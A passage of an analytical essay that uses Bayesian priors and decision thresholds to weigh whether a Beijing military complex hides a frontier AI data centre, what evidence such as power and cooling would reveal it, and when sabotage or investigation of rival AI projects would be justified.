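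The prior combines the chance that China is hiding a frontier AI site anywhere with the chance that such a site would be at this complex. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that AGI is a top priority for the Communist Party. If that is right, the first chance is higher, though a government can prioritise AGI without hiding a data centre.

Heuer's questions about deception help with the second part. Someone planning a cover story would like a command centre because it would explain the guards. But they would know that foreign intelligence services watch any new Chinese command centre closely, and that it would be a target in a war. They might prefer an ordinary commercial data centre in a remote province, where they would have to hide only its purpose.

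Suppose a sceptic gives the two parts probabilities of 5% and 2%, someone less sceptical 20% and 5%, and a believer 50% and 20%. Multiplying each pair gives priors of 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The calculation treats ordinary computing as three times as likely as little computing if there is no AI site.

| | Prior for an AI site | After the first three rows | If a search found the power supply | If a search didn't find it |
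|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.1% | 0.08% | 1.5% | 0.02% |
| Less sceptical | 1% | 0.8% | 13% | 0.2% |
| Believer | 10% | 8% | 63% | 2% |

On these assumptions, the probability of a frontier AI site is between about 0.1% and 8%. Nearly all of that range comes from the priors, because the evidence published so far hardly changes anyone's estimate. A search for the power supply could change the estimates much more. If it found nothing, even the believer's estimate would fall to 2%.

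### What to look for

A site with 500,000 H100-equivalents would need about 500 megawatts with Nvidia's chips, and about twice that with Huawei's less efficient ones. An investigator should therefore look for new high-voltage lines, substations or gas turbines, both on the site and beyond it. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Elon Musk's company xAI powered a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with turbines across the border in Mississippi.

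The site would also have to get rid of its heat. If evaporating water carried away 500 megawatts, the site would use roughly 18,000 tonnes of water a day. The lake could hide hot cooling equipment, as Webster suggests, but if it absorbed the heat, it would be unusually warm and might stay free of ice in the middle of a Beijing winter, which would be a clue.

Webster's argument for putting all the chips in one place also makes the hypothesis easier to test. If investigators found no power supply large enough for one huge site, a believer could suppose that China had split the project among several sites, but would then have one less reason to suspect this complex.

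Other useful evidence would be an informant in the supply chain reporting deliveries of more chips than any command centre needs, or AI engineers disappearing from their companies and turning up near the site. Reports of more guards, deeper tunnels or stricter rules on photography would add almost nothing.

Finding a large data centre wouldn't show that it was for AGI. A command centre might have far more computing power than expected because the army was processing satellite images or planning battles. An informant's description of the work would be better evidence of its purpose than another Epoch AI estimate of cooling capacity. According to 404 Media, those estimates can be too high or too low by a factor of two.

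### When to act on a small probability

A precaution can make sense even if the danger is improbable. Let *M* be the harm that acting would prevent if the secret project exists, and *F* the harm that acting would do if it doesn't. If *p* is the probability that the project exists, acting is better than doing nothing when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when *p* is greater than

*F* / (*F* + *M*)

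A state that suspects a rival of developing AI for hacking might tighten the security of its own networks, which does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. If tightening security would prevent 999 times as much harm when the suspicion is right as it would do when the suspicion is wrong, it is worth doing at any probability above 0.1%. For an action where the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%.

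The best-known argument for acting on a small probability is the "one-percent doctrine". According to the journalist Ron Suskind's 2006 book of that name, US vice president Dick Cheney was discussing reports in November 2001 that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda. Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that they were helping it build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain.

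Under the formula, a threshold of 1% is right only if acting would prevent at least 99 times as much harm as a false alarm would cause. That may be true of questioning the scientists or guarding nuclear material, but it is much less plausible for an invasion or an air strike. If a government attacked every site with a 1% chance of hiding a dangerous project, an average of 99 out of every 100 sites it attacked would have no such project.

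### False alarms and sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states can deter one another from trying to dominate the world with AI by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. To keep it stable, they recommend setting out clear steps of escalation, building AI data centres far from cities, and being more open about what happens inside data centres.

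Sabotage is dangerous if states can't tell an AI project from something else. On the illustrative figures, even the believer thinks there is a 92% chance that the Beijing complex contains no frontier AI site. So a missile aimed at the supposed data centre would probably hit a command centre built for nuclear war, and China might well conclude that a larger attack had begun. A cyberattack would kill fewer people directly, but it could cause the same fear if it disabled military communications by mistake.

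With so much harm possible on both sides, a threshold of 50% or more seems reasonable for a physical strike. The believer would reach it only after somebody found the power supply, and the other two observers would still be far below it.

The threat of sabotage can also make the evidence less informative. If governments expect rivals to attack data centres, they have a reason to bury and guard ordinary ones. Guards and tunnels would then be even weaker evidence of a secret project than they are now, and innocent sites would look more suspicious to anyone who didn't allow for this. Openness would help with declared sites, but a state could still suspect its rival of having undeclared ones.

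Jacob Stokes of CNAS, a former White House official, has urged US agencies to work out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures to stop China from achieving AGI, including strikes on its data centres. Whatever one thinks of such strikes, it is better to set the standard of evidence before a crisis, because officials who set it during one may lower it to match the evidence they have.

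A false alarm can do harm without any sabotage, because it can start the race it warned of. In November 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* is an article from China's military newspaper. The introduction to an English translation of it mentions the recommendation as a sign that the United States increasingly treats advanced AI as a strategic imperative and often cites China as a reason to race.

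### When it pays to find out more

A government can investigate a rumour first instead of immediately ignoring it or attacking. Investigating is worthwhile if the result could change what the government does and the mistakes it is likely to prevent would be worse than the drawbacks of investigating.

Suppose that missing a real project would do 100 units of harm and attacking an innocent site would do 50, so the threshold for sabotage is 33%. An investigation does 1 unit of harm. It has a 90% chance of finding a project that exists and a 5% chance of reporting one where none exists. The table gives the expected harm from each choice, assuming that sabotage always works and that the government acts on the result of the investigation only if doing so reduces expected harm.

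| Probability of a project | Do nothing | Sabotage now | Investigate first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.8 | 49.6 | 1.8 |
| 8% | 8 | 46 | 4.1 |
| 60% | 60 | 20 | 8 |
| 95% | 95 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Investigating is best in the two middle rows. At 8%, a positive result would raise the probability to 61%, above the threshold, while a negative one would lower it to less than 1%. At 95%, investigating isn't worthwhile because sabotage would be the better choice whatever the result.

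If the probability starts at 0.8%, a positive result would raise it only to about 13%, which isn't enough to justify sabotage. The investigation would still be useful if the government could do it in stages. If buying and studying satellite images cost 0.05 units and were as reliable as the full investigation, the government could start with the images and pay for the full investigation only if they looked suspicious. The expected harm would then be about 0.4 units, half that of doing nothing. This assumes that the two investigations make independent mistakes, so the second should use a different kind of evidence, such as an informant or shipping records.

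The main argument against investigating first is that the project might finish while analysts are still looking, and the government would then act too late. The government could reduce that risk by immediately taking the precautions that require few resources. It could also start with the quickest diagnostic test, such as a search for power lines, and leave the slower work of recruiting informants until later.

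It could ask to inspect the site, but a refusal would be weak evidence of a hidden AI project because, as with Saddam Hussein's obstruction, there are other reasons to refuse. Hardly any country would let a rival inspect its wartime headquarters. If China unexpectedly agreed to a thorough inspection, that would be strong evidence against a hidden project there, even before the inspectors arrived.
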